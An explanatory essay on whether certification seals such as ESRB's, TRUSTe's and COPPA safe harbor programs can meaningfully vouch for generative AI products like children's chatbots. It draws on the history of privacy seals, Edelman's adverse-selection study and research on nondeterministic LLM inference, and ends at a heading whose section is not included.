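# Can Certification Vouch for Generative AI Products?

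## What a certificate claims, and why generative products strain it

Certification lets a buyer rely on someone else's check of a product. The certifier, a body other than the seller, compares a product or company with a written standard and issues a certificate if it meets the standard. The certificate usually brings the right to display a seal, such as a logo on a box or in the footer of a website. Electrical appliances carry such seals, and so do many websites and apps for children.

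Generative AI products are new to certification. Most seal programs were developed around software that behaves the same way each time and rarely changes. A chatbot or a talking toy instead generates each reply on request by sampling from a probability distribution that a model has learned from large amounts of data. Dobriban points out in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) that such methods have no guarantee of correctness or safety by default. Whether a certificate for a generative product can be both true and useful to a parent depends on what the certifier claims in it.

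### The parts of a certification scheme

The standard lists the requirements. It may be a law, an international norm or the certifier's own document, which the certifier can also loosen. The certifier gathers evidence, asks for corrections and decides whether to grant the certificate. Often an accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses whether certifiers are competent and impartial. In some schemes a government agency approves them instead, and some seals have no such supervision.

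Every certificate has a scope, which sets out the product and version it covers, the requirements it applies to, and how long it lasts. When that period ends, usually after a year, the certifier repeats its check in a process called recertification. If a fault turns up before then, the certifier can revoke the certificate or suspend it, in which case the company must take down the seal until it has fixed the fault. To do either, the certifier must learn of the fault and act against a company that normally pays its fees.

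The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), the US video game industry's self-regulatory body, runs a program that illustrates these parts. According to ESRB's *Privacy Certified Seals*, a company signs a contract, pays an annual fee and submits a website, app, game or connected toy. Reviewers examine how the service handles personal data, and the company may display the seal once it has resolved every problem they found. The ESRB then carries out bi-annual reviews, occasional random spot checks, and extra reviews when someone notifies it of a change that could affect data practices. The standard for its Kids Seal follows COPPA, the US children's privacy law, and the program is a COPPA safe harbor, which gives membership legal weight.

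The seal covers less than a visitor might guess. The ESRB certifies services, not their operators, so a company with ten apps may submit two and leave the rest unchecked. The Kids Seal also does not guarantee compliance with state privacy laws. Its requirements concern data, so reviewers of a chatbot would look at what the operator records about a child and who receives it. The published summary of the requirements includes nothing about what the chatbot may tell the child.

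### Five things a certifier might assert

An imaginary children's chatbot holds one million conversations a day. Its operator rents a large language model from another company, gives it standing instructions (the system prompt) and uses a filter to block unsuitable replies before they reach the child. A certifier could truthfully use a seal on this product to make at least five different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

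| Assertion | What it would mean for the chatbot | Evidence the certifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data practices | The operator collects and shares children's data only as its privacy statement describes | The statement, the contracts with the model supplier and other recipients, and a capture of the data the app actually sends |
| Internal processes | Staff test each release, handle complaints and review incidents | Written procedures, and records showing that staff followed them over a period of months |
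| Behavior of a tested version | A particular version passed a particular set of tests on a particular date | The test conversations, the settings, the verdicts, and an identifier for the model, the system prompt and the filter |
| Measured failure rate | No more than a stated share of conversations breaks the standard | A random sample of conversations that resembles real use, and a judge whose own error rate the certifier knows |
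| Commitment to monitor and report | The operator will keep checking live conversations and report failures above a limit | A contract, continuing access to logs or to the live product, and a penalty for crossing the limit or staying silent |

The judge in the fourth row is the person or model that decides whether an output breaks the standard. The failure rate is the share of conversations, under stated conditions of use, in which the product breaks the standard. At a million conversations a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 100 bad conversations a day, and one in a million means about one.

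Data practices are the easiest of the five to certify, because they are largely set by ordinary code and contracts, with a finite list of data fields and recipients. But a chatbot can ask a child where she lives even if no form in the app has an address field, and her answer then stays in the conversation log. A certifier who checks only forms and databases would miss this.

Auditors know how to gather evidence on internal processes, but good processes are only indirect evidence of good conversations. An operator can follow all its procedures and still release a chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice. A statement that a particular version passed a test concerns behavior directly. It remains true of that version, but the product may change within a day, and the statement may then no longer describe it.

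A failure rate comes closest to what a parent wants to know. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with senior software practitioners, describes a growing recognition that nobody can assure a system with sampled outputs in the yes-or-no terms of classical safety engineering. Engineers already work with failure rates, and one architect mentioned in the study aims for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour in driver assistance. But a sample supports only an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result at a stated level of confidence, and even that holds only for conversations like those in the sample. Dobriban likewise notes that statistical guarantees for generative models in general hold for a distribution of prompts that represents the behavior of future users, and that nobody fully knows that distribution.

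A commitment to monitor differs from a certificate's other claims because most of the evidence for it does not exist when the certifier signs. The certifier can inspect the contract and the logging system, but only the operator's later conduct shows whether it keeps the commitment.

One logo can stand for any of the five. A parent who sees "certified" beside a chatbot will probably assume it covers what the chatbot tells children, even when the certifier examined only data handling.

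### What "nondeterministic" runs together

Generative products are hard to certify, and the usual explanation is that they are nondeterministic. That word covers several difficulties with different remedies. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort them by the layer at which variation enters, from the choice of a single word to the databases and web pages a system consults. Four matter most for certification: the random sampling of words, numerical variation that persists with sampling switched off, the open-ended range of inputs and long conversations, and changes to the model, the system prompt or the filter.

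Sampling is the best understood. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator usually sets. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy customer-service assistant with four possible next steps: looking up the order (score 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking a question (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). At T = 1 the assistant denies the request 1.9% of the time. At T = 0.5 that falls to about 0.1%, and at T = 2 it rises to 7.9%, although the model has not changed.

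If the denial breaks the standard, a tester who tries the case once at T = 1 will almost certainly miss it, and fifty repetitions would still miss it about 38% of the time. The certificate's scope should therefore include the temperature. Lowering the temperature just for the test would produce a figure that doesn't apply to the product as sold. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, relays a worked example by Miller in which lowering the temperature from one to zero shifted the expected score on a true-or-false question from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate.

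Sampling can be repeatable, however. The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same weights, input, settings and seed will produce identical text if the underlying arithmetic is also identical. Commercial services often don't meet that last condition.

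### The temperature-zero experiment

The same question can produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draw and always takes the highest-scoring token. Anthropic's documentation, as *GYROval* quotes it, warns that "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls" at this setting.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured the effect and traced its cause. The lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Once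 one token differs, the model generates every later token from a different preceding text, so further differences accumulate.

This happens because computers round such numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The lab found that the order varies with the number of user requests a server processes together in a batch. The server's low-level routines, known as kernels, split up the additions differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. In the example chatbot, one child's answer could change because more children were using it at the same time. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the parallel cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but when the lab repeated the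 same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, it got exactly the same result each time.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the three operations that add up long series of numbers (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each adds in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel.

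LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced the same month that SGLang, a widely used open-source model server, had adopted the method. But *GYROval* puts the loss of throughput at roughly a third and notes that hosted services currently offer no guarantee of determinism. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a method with less overhead, reports a test in which throughput fell by 56% when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. It suggests that this may be why deterministic operation remains largely confined to debugging and verification.

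*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how rounding affects token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes. The effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. So rounding mostly matters when two answers have similar probabilities, such as "Queens" and "New York City", and is less likely to overturn a refusal that the model strongly favors. Its effect on the failure rate over a million conversations is probably small. Changing the serving software can matter more. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a paper on caching in model servers, cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only that software changed. A certifier who tests a model in a laboratory, on a different setup from the one that serves the children, could therefore be off by more than rounding alone would cause.

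### What repeatable outputs would leave in place

Suppose the operator of the children's chatbot sets the temperature to zero, uses batch-invariant kernels, and runs the same chips everywhere. The same conversation now always gets the same replies, but this does not make the chatbot ordinary software that a certifier could test once and then approve.

The range of inputs has not shrunk, though. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. They are counting possible model outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to what a child could type. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but there are still far more meaningful ones than any list of tests could cover. Repeatability also doesn't mean that similar questions get similar answers, and a tester may have checked "how do I make slime" but not "how do i make slime without mom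 knowing". Long conversations are even harder to cover, because every message and reply becomes part of the input to the next reply. When a child has been talking for an hour about a bullying classmate, the chatbot is responding to a conversation that no set of single-question tests covers.

The failure rate is the average, over all the conversations children start, of the probability that the chatbot fails in each. That probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 in a sampled product, but in a repeatable product it is exactly 0 or 1 for a given series of messages, so the only remaining randomness comes from the children. The certifier still doesn't know which series of messages lead to failure or how often they occur, and so has to estimate the average from a sample. Dobriban adds that a model made deterministic still has no built-in guarantee of correctness. Determinism may even concentrate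 the harm, since a popular question with a bad answer now gets that answer every time.

The one exception would be a chatbot that offered a menu of 200 fixed story requests with no free typing, started afresh after each story, and always gave the same output for the same request. A certifier could then read all 200 outputs and vouch for every one instead of estimating from a sample, but few people would buy such a limited product as a chatbot.

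A product can also change even if its outputs are repeatable. The operator can rewrite the system prompt or loosen the filter overnight, and the model supplier can replace the model, perhaps without telling the operator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that always choosing the most likely token does not stop a provider from updating a model or a database from changing. After such a change, the certificate describes an earlier version of the product. Repeatability does make such changes easier to detect. If a stored set of questions has always produced the same answers, a single different answer proves that something has changed, whereas with sampled outputs an outsider needs statistical tests to tell a new model from ordinary variation. Investigators could also replay a conversation that went wrong, if the operator had kept the full record.

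So even repeatable outputs would leave the last two difficulties, open-ended inputs and product changes, in place. The case is stronger for open-ended inputs, since repeatability does make a change easier to notice, although the old certificate would still not cover the changed product.

### The video game notice on online play

Video game raters faced the problem of open-ended inputs decades before chatbots. The ESRB has assigned age ratings to games since 1994, and at least three trained raters assess each boxed game without playing it through. ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that many games run to 50 hours or more and that players can take many different paths. Instead, publishers disclose the relevant content. The board play-tests many games after release to catch omissions, which fines of up to $1 million are meant to deter. This arrangement is workable because publishers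 know what they put into their games.

Online play broke that condition, since strangers could now say anything to a child through the game. In 1997 the ESRB introduced a notice to warn consumers about user-created content. Its best-known wording is "Online Interactions Not Rated by the ESRB". An undated FTC announcement for parents quotes another, "Game Experience May Change During Online Play", and explains that player-created content is not rated. The current label, "Users Interact", was first assigned to digital games in 2012 and to boxed games in 2018. It covers voice chat, text chat and shared content, according to the ESA, the industry's trade association. The ESRB's *Ratings Guide* states that such labels do not affect the age rating.

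The notice is unusually candid for a certification, because it states the limit of the board's scope on the label, where a parent in a shop would see it. But the notice is the same for a game with careful moderators and for one with none, so it gives a publisher no reason to hire any. A game can still carry an E for Everyone next to a warning that the rating doesn't cover the other players. European raters have begun to treat some online features differently. TechSpot reported in 2026 that games with loot boxes (paid random rewards) and other live-service elements would lose their all-ages ratings in European countries after June, while the ESRB had no plans to follow. Raters can apply such a rule without predicting what will happen online, because they can easily check whether a game has a feature.

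The notice works less well for the children's chatbot. A game's unrated part comes from other players and sits beside a large body of content that raters can assess, whereas the operator's own product generates the chatbot's unrated part, which is nearly everything the child encounters. A seal with the words "conversations not rated" would be accurate but nearly useless as a guide to the chatbot's behavior. The exclusions would have to be narrower to be useful, for instance that the certifier tested only English conversations of up to thirty turns, with the model, prompt and filter in service on a given date.

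## TRUSTe and the first web privacy seals

Privacy seals for websites appeared in the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was considering whether to regulate online privacy. TRUSTe, a California nonprofit that started in June 1997, ran the best-known program. In July 1999 the FTC described such programs as a "particularly promising development in self-regulation". By then TRUSTe had more than 500 licensees, and BBBOnline, a rival program from the Council of Better Business Bureaus, had 42. These seals covered only data practices, the easiest kind of claim to certify. TRUSTe's record is therefore a fairly lenient test of whether a certifier funded by its clients' fees will check those clients properly.

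### How the seal worked

Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year, according to Edelman (2009), *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. TRUSTe (2000) described its procedure when it asked the FTC to approve its children's seal. An applicant filled in a self-assessment sheet and submitted its privacy statement, the page that tells visitors what data a site collects and who receives it. A TRUSTe representative checked that the statement matched the sheet, asked for clearer wording where necessary and reviewed the site. Afterwards TRUSTe reviewed the site periodically and took complaints through a service called Watchdog. It also "seeded" sites by submitting unique user details and monitoring what happened to them. If it suspected a violation, it could send in an outside auditor and eventually revoke the seal.

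Seeding tests what a site does, because if a unique email address given to the site starts receiving a stranger's advertising, the site must have passed it on. But much of the initial check compared two documents from the applicant. The standard was also undemanding. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe at first required only a privacy policy, and he found that some of its later rules repeated existing duties, such as the unsubscribe function that federal spam law already required.

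TRUSTe (2007) told the public that its seal meant a website "keeps its promises to protect your privacy". In a consumer guide, it wrote that privacy seals were the hardest kind to obtain and the only kind that "probes what happens behind the scenes". Visitors often assumed even more. Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024), in *Why so skeptical?*, cite a study in which over half of consumers wrongly believed that the certifier had approved a company's business practices. But Edelman points out that TRUSTe's own terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

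### Edelman's comparison

Benjamin Edelman, an economist, first published his study in 2006 as a doctoral student and revised it in 2009. To find out whether certified sites deserved more trust than others, he needed a measure of their conduct that did not come from TRUSTe, so he used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a single-use email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups, security exploits and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board.

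His sample was about half a million of the most popular websites, according to a large US internet provider. He counted a site as untrustworthy if SiteAdvisor rated it unfavorably.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

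Nearly 95% of TRUSTe's members passed SiteAdvisor's tests, but they were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Site complexity was a more serious concern, because TRUSTe's members ran complex sites, which can fail the tests in more ways than a static page can. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with email forms or downloads. The association between the seal and trustworthiness was still negative and significant, though his estimate was about half as large (a coefficient of −0.19, against −0.36 for the full sample without controls). Complexity therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

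BBBOnline's members did better than average, but the evidence is thin. At the general rate of 2.5%, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman reports that industry sources credited BBBOnline's closer evaluation of applicants, who also had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. This evaluation took time, and BBBOnline had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy program to new applicants. Its less demanding Reliability seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members.

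### How a lax check attracts the wrong companies

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the tendency of a cheap or lax seal to attract the companies that most need to look trustworthy. A certifier starts with reputable members, and visitors come to associate the seal with them. The seal is then worth money to any site that shows it, and most to a site that visitors would otherwise avoid, since a household name gains little from more reassurance. A strict certifier would turn the dubious site away or make it change its business, but a lax one admits it for the usual fee and has little short-run reason to refuse, because refusals earn nothing. As dubious sites join, the average member becomes less trustworthy, but visitors go on trusting the seal until they notice.

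Who buys a seal depends heavily on how well the certifier checks applicants. Suppose, using invented figures, that a seal costs $5,000 a year and brings in $4,000 for a famous shop and $20,000 for a spammer. If both would pass, only the spammer buys it. But if the certifier catches nine spammers in ten and keeps the fee either way, the spammer can expect only $2,000 from a $5,000 application and doesn't apply. The shop may then find the seal worth buying, because visitors have more reason to trust it.

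Edelman also states formally when a seal is informative. Let *t* mean that a site is trustworthy and *s* that it has the seal. By Bayes' rule,

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)]

Seeing the seal should raise a visitor's estimate that a site is trustworthy, P(t), only if trustworthy sites hold the seal more often than untrustworthy ones, or P(s | t) > P(s | not t). In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, against 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew only these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

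If visitors were fully informed, they would ignore such a seal and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it can survive if some visitors are naive or learn slowly, in which case later members benefit from the trust that early, reputable members earned. Old membership lists fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is lower than the 5.4% for popular sites because it covers the whole membership.) But Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and applied SiteAdvisor's later verdicts to the old lists, so the trend is suggestive at best.

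### Does TRUSTe's reply answer the finding?

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's study, saying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. These figures describe TRUSTe's effort and don't address Edelman's finding about results. A certifier can refuse 12% of applicants and still have worse members than average if many dubious companies apply or if it refuses the wrong ones. TRUSTe also didn't say how large the changes were, and a reworded privacy statement would count as one. To rebut the finding, TRUSTe needed to compare its members' conduct with that of other sites on a measure it accepted, and it did not do so.

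TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor was not "an authority on privacy". SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam, downloads and scams, while TRUSTe's seal concerned the disclosure and use of personal data. Edelman's own comparison of the rules shows that the web seal set no limits on software downloads, links to bad sites or the number of emails, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking the standard. The 5.4% is therefore not the share of members that broke their privacy promises. Edelman defended SiteAdvisor's data as a proxy for what users care about, and he seems right on that narrower point. People who took the seal as a general sign of a decent business were mistaken.

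The limits of the seal were also hard to find. In a comment under TRUSTe's reply, a reader calling himself Lampie complained that TRUSTe had declined to act on privacy complaints against Microsoft, Apple and RealNetworks because the data had passed through software, not the companies' websites. He could find no mention of this exclusion on TRUSTe's site.

TRUSTe also failed to prevent abuse that fell within the seal's scope. Gratis Internet sold the details of 7.2 million users although its privacy policy promised not to. According to Edelman, TRUSTe investigated the company in 2004 after complaints and cleared it. TRUSTe replied that it had later terminated Gratis publicly, before New York's attorney general sued. Edelman also counted 3,416 complaints to Watchdog since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to require a change or an on-site audit, or to revoke a seal. He cites a TRUSTe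 fact sheet that listed two revocations in ten years.

TRUSTe and Edelman also argued over four sites he had named. TRUSTe said that Direct Revenue, which made advertising software known for installing itself without consent, and Maxmoolah, a "free gift" site, had left the program. It said that a third, FunWebProducts, had appeared on its member list only because of a database error, and that the fourth, the tracking-software company Webhancer, would have to submit its software to a new program. Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that Webhancer still had it. A commenter writing on TRUSTe's behalf conceded that some companies were no longer in the program because Edelman had pointed them out. She described his job as weeding out "the bad guys" and TRUSTe's as getting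 companies to change. That work may be useful, but a visitor cannot tell from a seal whether a company has finished changing.

### Missed reviews and skipped pages

The FTC's case concerned TRUSTe's promises about its own work. TRUSTe stated in the program rules on its website that members were recertified every year. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015), TRUSTe conducted no annual review in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The agency also objected to a sentence describing TRUSTe as an independent nonprofit, which TRUSTe had required clients to include in their privacy policies. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008 but kept recertifying clients who still used the sentence, some until the fall of 2013. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented on this count, noting in a statement released by the FTC that the wording was true when TRUSTe supplied it.

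TRUSTe said that the missed reviews affected clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10% of those due. *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2014) quotes TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, as saying that the company reviewed these clients when their agreements came up for renewal, which for the vast majority was every other year. This makes the lapse smaller than the headline number suggests, but it also means that TRUSTe skipped reviews in the years when it had no contract to renew. Visitors had no practical way to tell, because the seal looked the same either way.

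TRUSTe and the FTC settled in November 2014, and the FTC made the order final in March 2015. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015), TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid $200,000, or at most $200 for each missed review. The order bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its corporate status, or how or how often it checks companies, until at least March 2035. For ten years, TRUSTe had to give the FTC sworn annual statements on its children's program, with the number of new seals and a detailed account of how it assessed new and existing members. It also had to keep records of assessments, complaints and disciplinary actions. The order did not require an estimate of how many certified sites broke the rules, the figure Edelman had tried to supply. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, and others had asked unsuccessfully for stronger terms.

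New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, then found fault with TRUSTe's reviews. As a COPPA safe harbor program, TRUSTe had to check whether members' sites let outside companies track children. According to Stein (2017), in *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program*, the attorney general alleged that TRUSTe's scans for tracking code left out "most or all" of the children's pages. TRUSTe also allegedly withheld relevant results from clients and accepted their word that the trackers it did find were lawful. Hunton (2017) reports that the program had 32 customers, so the volume of work is unlikely to have been the obstacle. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications* names Hasbro.com and Roblox.com among the sites.

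TRUSTe settled in April 2017 for $100,000. It agreed to scan a substantial portion of each client's site, tell clients about every tracker it found, and judge for itself whether each one complied with the law. Babel said the investigation covered a period before the FTC's order and that most of the measures were already in place.

Tracking code is ordinary software that a scanner can detect, so TRUSTe's failures didn't come from the difficulties that generative products add. But a certifier who tested a children's chatbot only with questions written by adults would be examining the wrong part of the product, much as TRUSTe did when it skipped pages. The client's fee probably contributed to TRUSTe's failures, but TRUSTe's history alone can't prove that. Later experiments that changed how auditors were paid provide better evidence.

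### When people learn that a seal is unreliable

A certifier might still fear for its reputation if the public punished it for bad seals. To test how people react to such seals, Lins and colleagues ran an online experiment with 757 US participants. Everyone looked at the website of a fictional cloud storage service, MyCloudDrive, which displayed an invented seal called "Trusted Cloud". Four groups then each read a different version of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and the certifier as credible or not. A control group read no article. The researchers modeled the negative versions partly on TRUSTe's scandals.

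Participants who read that the seal was reliable and the certifier credible were significantly less skeptical than each of the other three groups, who read bad news about the seal, the certifier, or both. Those who read only that the certifier lacked credibility rated the seal about as unreliable as those who read that the seal was unreliable too. The more people mistrusted the certifier, the more they mistrusted the service, MyCloudDrive, and suspected it of using the seal to manipulate them. The researchers call this a "boomerang effect".

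That term may be too strong. Every group saw the seal, so the experiment can't show that a discredited seal is worse than none. The articles explained only about 6% to 9% of the variation in skepticism, and participants rated an imaginary service instead of choosing a real one. They had also just read about the seal's faults, unlike most visitors to a real website. TRUSTe's members kept displaying its seal through the seven years of missed reviews. If such failures do become public, honest members are harmed too, and a well-known company that gained little from the seal has the most reason to drop it.

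## COPPA safe harbor programs: a seal with legal effect

The FTC approves safe harbor programs under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and a company that follows an approved program's rules counts as complying with the federal rule on children's data. This gives a safe harbor seal legal force, which TRUSTe's general web seal lacked. The programs developed for ordinary websites and apps, but at least one, kidSAFE, now also offers its seal for chatbots and AI toys.

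### What COPPA requires

Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the FTC's COPPA Rule, which sets out the detailed duties, took effect in April 2000. The rule applies to online services directed to children under 13, and to other services whose operators actually know they collect personal information from such children. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which announced the latest amendments, puts the number of these operators at about 6,140.

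An operator must tell parents what it collects and why, both directly and in a notice on its site. It needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information. Parents can review this information, have it deleted and stop further collection. The operator must keep the information secure and delete it when it no longer needs it. It may not make a child hand over more information than an activity reasonably requires. All of these duties concern personal information.

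### Approval, and what a member gains

*Safe harbor programs*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the approval procedure. An applicant sends the FTC its guidelines, a provision-by-provision comparison with the COPPA Rule, and an account of its business model and its technical means of checking members. The FTC invites public comment and decides within 180 days. The applicant must show that its guidelines protect children at least about as well as the rule does, that it will review every member comprehensively at least once a year, and that it will discipline members who break the guidelines. The discipline requirement is loose, since a program can meet it through public reporting of violations, payments to the Treasury, referral of repeat offenders to the FTC, or "any other equally effective action".

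A program cannot change its guidelines without the FTC's approval, so it can't quietly loosen its own standard as an unsupervised certifier can.

In return, a member "will be deemed to be in compliance" with the rule's main requirements if it complies with the program's guidelines. A member that breaks the guidelines loses this protection but may still get gentler treatment, because the FTC must consider its history in the program, any steps it took to fix the problem and any discipline it received before deciding whether to investigate or bring a case. The programs advertise this benefit. The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), the oldest of them, tells companies in BBB National Programs' *CARU Safe Harbor Program and Requirements* that compliant participants are "essentially insulated from FTC enforcement action". kidSAFE says its certification helps shield products from the threat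 of FTC fines. California's 2026 laws give audits of AI products a weaker legal effect.

The FTC can still bring a COPPA case against a member, demand a program's complaint files and assessment results, and revoke the program's approval. Safe harbor protection covers only the COPPA Rule, so a member that lies to parents can also face a case under the general law against deceptive practices.

Legal protection can add to the adverse selection that Edelman described, because it is worth most to companies that have reason to fear FTC enforcement. A program can correct these companies' practices if it checks them thoroughly, but would otherwise shield them from enforcement.

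### What the programs check

In CARU's audit, as BBB National Programs describes it, reviewers check what data the product collects and how long the company keeps it, search for the company's own trackers and those of third parties, and read the privacy policy, notices and terms of service. CARU gives the company a list of problems with instructions for fixing them, and awards the seal once the company has fixed them. It then monitors the product and alerts the company to new problems.

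The other programs work similarly. kidSAFE lists six steps: pay for membership, undergo an audit, fix the gaps with kidSAFE's guidance, receive the seal, accept monitoring, and repeat the process every year. PRIVO (2021) said it reported on several hundred apps, games, websites and platforms at least twice a year, carried out random assessments, and reviewed a service again when it changed. PRIVO's schedule, like the ESRB's, is stricter than the rule's annual minimum.

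One of CARU's seals, "General Audiences", goes to services that are *not* directed to children. BBB National Programs gives the example of a candy maker's website with recipes and a careers page. CARU checks that the site is not aimed at children and that the company has a process for deleting a child's data or getting a parent's consent if it learns that a child is using the site. A parent could easily take this seal to mean that the site is meant for children. BBB National Programs warns that a safe harbor seal does not indicate whether a service's content is appropriate for children under 13, but the warning is on a page written mainly for companies.

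### Did certified apps behave better?

In 2018, academic researchers published a test of 5,855 free Android apps for children. They ran each app with software that tapped at random, and recorded what the app sent over the network. Because no parent was involved, any location or contact details were sent without parental consent. About 57% of the apps showed a potential violation of COPPA, and 4.8% sent location or contact details.

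The researchers then looked at certified apps. Most programs did not publish lists of their members, so they searched the web for seals, privacy policies and verification links, and found 237 apps certified by the seven programs that existed then.

| Program | Certified apps found | Sent location or contact details | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARU | 66 | 1 | 1.5% |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 | 12.3% |
| ESRB | 43 | 1 | 2.3% |
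| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 | 9.5% |
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 | 41.7% |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |
| Aristotle | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All certified apps | 237 | 24 | 10.1% |
| All apps tested | 5,855 | about 280 | 4.8% |

Certified apps were thus about twice as likely as children's apps in general to send such details without consent. About a third of certified apps also sent identifiers to advertising or analytics companies whose terms prohibited use in children's apps, compared with 19% of all the apps.

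The results varied widely among programs, however. TRUSTe, whose scans New York's attorney general had faulted a year earlier, accounts for 10 of the 24 apps. Without it the share falls to 6.6%, close enough to the general rate of 4.8% that chance could explain the gap. CARU and the ESRB together had two such apps out of 109, where the general rate would predict about five, but chance would produce two or fewer about one time in ten. So the study gives good evidence that certification as a whole did not improve behavior, and weaker evidence that careful programs differed from careless ones.

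These were potential violations, since some apps may have qualified for exemptions that the software could not detect. Random tapping also gets stuck at login screens and parental gates, so it misses some of what an app does. The results are now eight years old, and the products have since changed or disappeared. The results remain useful mainly because they include measurements of what certified products did, which are missing from the programs' own accounts of their procedures.

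### Aristotle and Miniclip

In more than two decades, the FTC has removed one program, which was run by Aristotle International and approved in 2012. In early 2021 the FTC warned the company that it might not be monitoring its members sufficiently, and found its response inadequate. FTC staff then told Aristotle they would recommend revoking its approval, and it withdrew on June 1. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said a program has "a clear conflict of interest" when the companies it polices also fund it. The FTC did not estimate in its announcement how many of Aristotle's members had broken the rules, so the case doesn't show how much harm a bad program does.

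An earlier case involved Miniclip, a Swiss maker of online games that joined CARU's program in 2009. CARU terminated its membership in 2015, but according to the FTC, Miniclip kept claiming to be a member until mid-2019. The 2020 settlement prohibited further false claims but imposed no fine.

Chopra (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra Regarding Miniclip and the COPPA Safe Harbors*, supported the settlement but called terminations "exceedingly rare" and complained that the reasons for Miniclip's remained secret. He also warned that if the FTC learned of a termination too late, a five-year time limit could prevent it from seeking penalties. CARU's Dona Fraser replied, in IAPP's *Oversight, transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated*, that terminations are rare because the goal is to work with companies until they comply. Georgetown law professor Angela Campbell asked why the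 FTC had not pursued the violations that presumably led to the expulsion.

Fraser's answer is reasonable but incomplete. A program that gets an app fixed protects the app's users better than one that expels it, but outsiders can't tell whether a program has few terminations because its members comply or because it rarely checks them. Chopra's proposals included regular votes on whether each program should keep its approval, public data on complaints and discipline, and limits on the consulting that programs' affiliates sell to members.

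### What changed in 2025

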